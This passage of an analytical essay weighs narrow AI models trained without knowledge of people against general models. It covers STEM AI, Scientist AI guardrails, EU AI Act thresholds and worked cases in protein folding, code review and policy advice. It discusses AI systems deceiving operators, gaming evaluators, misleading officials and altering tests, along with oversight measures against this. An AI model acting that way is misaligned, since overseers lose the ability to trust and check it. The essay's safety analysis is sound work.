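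Many researchers hope to use early advanced AI to help make later systems safe. The more distinctive objection is that STEM AI, unlike the other ten proposals, couldn't do this. Hubinger argued that aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them, and STEM AI is supposed to be safe because it doesn't. Its discoveries might also make powerful, dangerous AI easier to build without improving our understanding of how to control it. Hubinger suggested steering STEM AI towards discoveries that might help with alignment, such as the technology to emulate a human brain, but was unsure whether this would work.

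This objection is slightly too strong, since a theorem prover with no information about people could still check the mathematics in an AI safety paper. But it couldn't do the harder task of checking whether the theorem describes what people want.

Hubinger did not think that narrow training alone would make such a system safe. A sufficiently capable STEM AI might still acquire goals that conflict with human interests, or design another AI that reasons about the world outside the STEM AI's restricted subject. Developers would also have to prevent it from pursuing goals at all, or from choosing outputs for their later effects. Hubinger hoped that leaving out human models would make this easier, because a system that models agents may be more likely to become an agent.

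These concerns matter for anyone who sees narrow models as a route to safe advanced AI in general. They mostly don't apply to a service like AlphaFold 2, which doesn't design other AI systems and was never meant to help align them.

### Could developers afford to hold back?

Shah accepted in 2019 that it was probably technically possible to build AI systems without human models, but doubted that it was strategically feasible. The world would have to refrain from building the most useful systems until researchers had solved the problems that human models cause. Shah could see this happening through very strong global coordination, or if a single developer got so far ahead that it could prevent everyone else from building dangerous AI.

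In the worked case, both routes keep users from leaving, because an agreement would stop rivals from offering a riskier general model and a dominant developer would have no serious rivals.

Shah thought the second route especially difficult. The leading developer would need its AI's help to take control of the situation, but an AI without human models couldn't consider how society would respond to any step in the plan. People would have to devise the plan themselves and use the AI only for particular technical feats. Shah admitted that he based this judgement on little more than intuition.

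In 2021, Garrabrant still wanted researchers to study the approach alongside others, but he conceded elsewhere that *Thoughts on Human Models* had failed to persuade people partly because it offered no viable alternative to existing plans. Shah remained unwilling to put resources into the idea. He preferred a plan that was likely to work and might halve the risk over one that was unlikely to work at all.

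The best reply to Shah is that users in some markets already prefer narrow models. Biologists use specialised folding programs and chess players use Stockfish without anyone having coordinated it. In these markets V is zero or negative and no users leave, so any reduction in risk justifies the narrow model. Developers of new services in similar fields can get the same benefit without anyone's agreement.

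But this reply is most convincing for the systems that pose the least risk. A folding program was never likely to deceive its operators. Shah and Garrabrant worry about general systems that can plan, persuade and write software, and customers want those systems for abilities that depend on knowledge of people. The reply therefore shows that Shah's objection doesn't apply to every service, but the objection still largely holds for the most capable systems.

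A compromise is to restrict the tasks AI is used for instead of its training data. In an exchange with Garrabrant, Shah supported efforts to avoid giving AI strong incentives to learn manipulation, for example by coordinating to use it mainly for science and manufacturing and not for marketing or recommendations. Developers would give up less under such an agreement because they could still use general models for the permitted work, but those models would still contain information about their evaluators.

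### What researchers and laboratories want now

Michaud, the physicist Max Tegmark and their colleagues still argue for narrow tools, which they suggest may have fewer dangerous abilities, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, and may be easier to understand and verify. They also point out that an AI needs a wide range of skills to operate on its own, so a collection of narrow tools might reduce the risk of losing control of AI and leave people with more say over the future. These arguments motivated their research, but the experiments examined how to make models narrow and did not test whether narrow models behave better.

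They also concede that the most competent systems in any particular domain are now general ones. This is true of programming and most work with language, but specialized systems still lead in protein structure and chess. Their example of waste is a coding assistant with a large amount of knowledge it never needs. Much of that knowledge, such as Roman history, is probably harmless, and removing it would add little safety.

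The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to restrict an AI's goals more than its knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true or that an event will happen. People could use it to speed up research, including on safer AI, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

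Bengio and colleagues mention narrowing an AI's knowledge as one way to reduce risk, along with limiting its actions and how far ahead it can plan, but their own proposal, Scientist AI, relies on broad knowledge. They want it to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it, and to understand dangerous agents well enough to predict when those agents will deceive. A guardrail needs to know about deception to work against a deceptive AI.

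A narrow model lacks the knowledge to game its evaluators deliberately. A Scientist AI would have that knowledge but, if the design worked, no disposition to use it that way. A Scientist AI could cover far more tasks, but it is technically harder to achieve. Bengio and colleagues hope to train it towards a single correct set of probabilities, so that more computing power would make it more accurate and safer. By comparison, the developer of a protein-folding model only has to leave data about people out of the training set.

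The leading laboratories build on general models and try to manage the risks. Some want these models to help with safety research. In an undated post, Shah, now at Google DeepMind, compares this to hiring (rohinmshah, in *rohinmshah's shortform*). A manager wants the most competent people available, even if they are more competent than the manager, because they will usually do the work better. One danger is that the manager isn't skilled enough to recognise when a hire's work is poor. Shah thinks such risks are more severe with AI and need mitigation, but do not change the overall approach.

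Kumar and Garrabrant described that danger as the loss of an independent audit. Shah therefore disagrees with them mostly about whether better oversight can contain it, and whether avoiding it is worth giving up so much ability. Laboratories still use narrow models for some scientific work, but no major laboratory appears to be trying to replace its general assistant with a collection of models trained from scratch.

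### Do European rules favour narrow models?

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, places duties on providers of "general-purpose" models. If those duties were expensive to meet and did not apply to narrow models, the law would reduce V.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An H100 chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 69,000 hours to perform that many operations, at a cost of about $140,000.

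Narrow models don't count as general-purpose even if their training computation is far above the threshold. The Commission's examples include models for chess, weather and physical systems trained with 10²⁴ operations. A model that transcribes speech meets the rough test because it produces text, but the Commission wouldn't treat it as general-purpose if transcription were all it could do well. OpenFold3-preview 2 took about 86,000 H100-hours to train and may well have passed the computing threshold, but it predicts the positions of atoms and does not write text.

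Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free, open-source models are exempt from some of this. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission would enforce all these duties, including with fines, from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

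These duties fall mainly on the company that trained the foundation model. A developer who fine-tunes it normally becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the original took 10²⁴ operations, the one-third threshold is about 70,000 times what the fine-tuning used. Even a developer who exceeded the threshold would only have to document the changes.

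So the rules barely affect the choice for most developers. The duties for general-purpose models don't apply to someone who trains a protein-folding model from scratch or to someone who fine-tunes a chatbot to fold proteins. Foundation models may become slightly more expensive as their providers pass on the cost of compliance, but that cost is spread over many customers. The rules matter more to a company deciding whether to train its own large general model.

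The test also doesn't measure a model's knowledge of evaluators. A transcription model can learn a great deal about people from recorded speech and still count as narrow. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model fine-tuned to be particularly good at one task may still be general-purpose.

Separate rules cover high-risk uses of AI, whatever kind of model the developer chooses. The blogger abeldantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, interprets EU guidance on these rules to mean that a system sold as able to do anything is high-risk unless its provider genuinely limits or excludes the high-risk uses. If that reading is right, the law gives developers a reason to restrict a system's permitted uses, which they can do with a general model without retraining it.

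Liability law and regulatory requirements could change the balance more. Liability law could make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, which would help bring a company's calculation closer to everyone else's. The Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability. A regulator could also require an independently trained model for a particular safety check, such as testing the output of a medical AI. Because the requirement would apply to every company in the market, users couldn't leave for a rival that ignored it. This would be the kind of coordination Shah thought necessary, but for one task instead of the whole field.

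### Protein structure

A laboratory that needs protein structures should use a narrow model. Specialist systems are more accurate, so V is negative unless the laboratory has to pay for a lot of new data. Few users would leave for a general model that does the job less well. The rule therefore favours the narrow model even if the safety gain is close to zero.

That safety gain probably comes more from the narrow model's lack of general skills than from its not knowing about evaluators, because laboratory measurements are a sound check on either kind of model. The laboratory still has to guard against misuse.

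If customers want to describe what they need in English, the developer can add a chatbot to prepare the input, as long as a fixed program still selects the results.

### Code review

A code review service checks proposed changes to a program for mistakes. A reviewer has to understand what the programmer was trying to do, which often means reading comments, documentation and complaints from users. General models are much better at this, so V is large. Customers can also switch to another service easily.

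The safety gain from training on code alone is small, because the model would still learn a lot about its evaluators from the code. Suppose this training reduced the yearly risk of a 500-unit harm from 2% to 1.8%. That would prevent one unit of expected harm a year, so it would be worthwhile only if the developer lost less than one unit of value a year.

Even that may be optimistic, because a code reviewer's safety depends partly on how well it reviews code. If the narrow model misses security flaws that a general one would catch, p_n could be higher than p_g, making the narrow model both less useful and more dangerous.

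European law doesn't favor training a code model from scratch either. The Commission counts code as text, so a code model trained from scratch with more than 10²³ operations would meet the rough test for a general-purpose model. Its developer could argue that it isn't general-purpose because it can only review code, but a developer who fine-tuned an existing model would rarely need to make that argument.

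The better choice is a general model with narrow permissions. It can read the code and comment on it but not change the tests or approve its own suggestions, and the developer can keep some tests hidden from it. Using several checks also helps, especially if they fail independently. One reader of Kumar and Garrabrant's essay imagined three safety measures that each work 60% of the time, where any one is enough to prevent an accident. The chance that at least one works is about 94% (1 − 0.4³) if they fail independently, but only 60% if they always fail together.

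Two chatbots that learned from much the same internet text probably fall between those extremes. A program that checks code by fixed rules is likely to fail for different reasons than a chatbot, so adding one to a general reviewer may improve safety more than adding a second chatbot. The narrow tool would be a poor replacement for the reviewer, but it is valuable as a check.

### Policy advice

Suppose a health ministry wants advice on whether to tax sugary drinks. Officials would judge the advice by reading it, and it might take years to find out whether it was right. An AI adviser trained on information about what officials find convincing could easily mislead them, so keeping information about evaluators out of the training data would be most valuable in cases like this.

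It is also where a developer is least likely to achieve it. Good advice requires predicting how shoppers, companies and voters will react, and weighing some people's health against the cost to others. The records a model would learn this from are full of people persuading one another. A model trained without them could offer so little useful advice that V would be nearly the whole value of the service.

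The realistic alternative to a general model is therefore to do without AI advice. If the advice provides 8 units of benefit a year and its expected harm is 10 units, the ministry should not use it until someone has reduced the risk. If having experts check every claim cuts the expected harm to 4 units but uses up 2 units of the benefit, the service provides a net benefit of 2 units a year.

The ministry can also give part of the question to a narrow model. A model trained only on prices and sales could forecast how purchases would respond to the tax, and officials could compare its forecasts with later sales. It would learn something about shoppers but nothing about how officials read reports, as long as the developer trained it on actual sales and never on whether the ministry liked its forecasts. A general model could then gather evidence and explain the options, with the sales forecast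 going directly to the officials so that the general model couldn't alter it.
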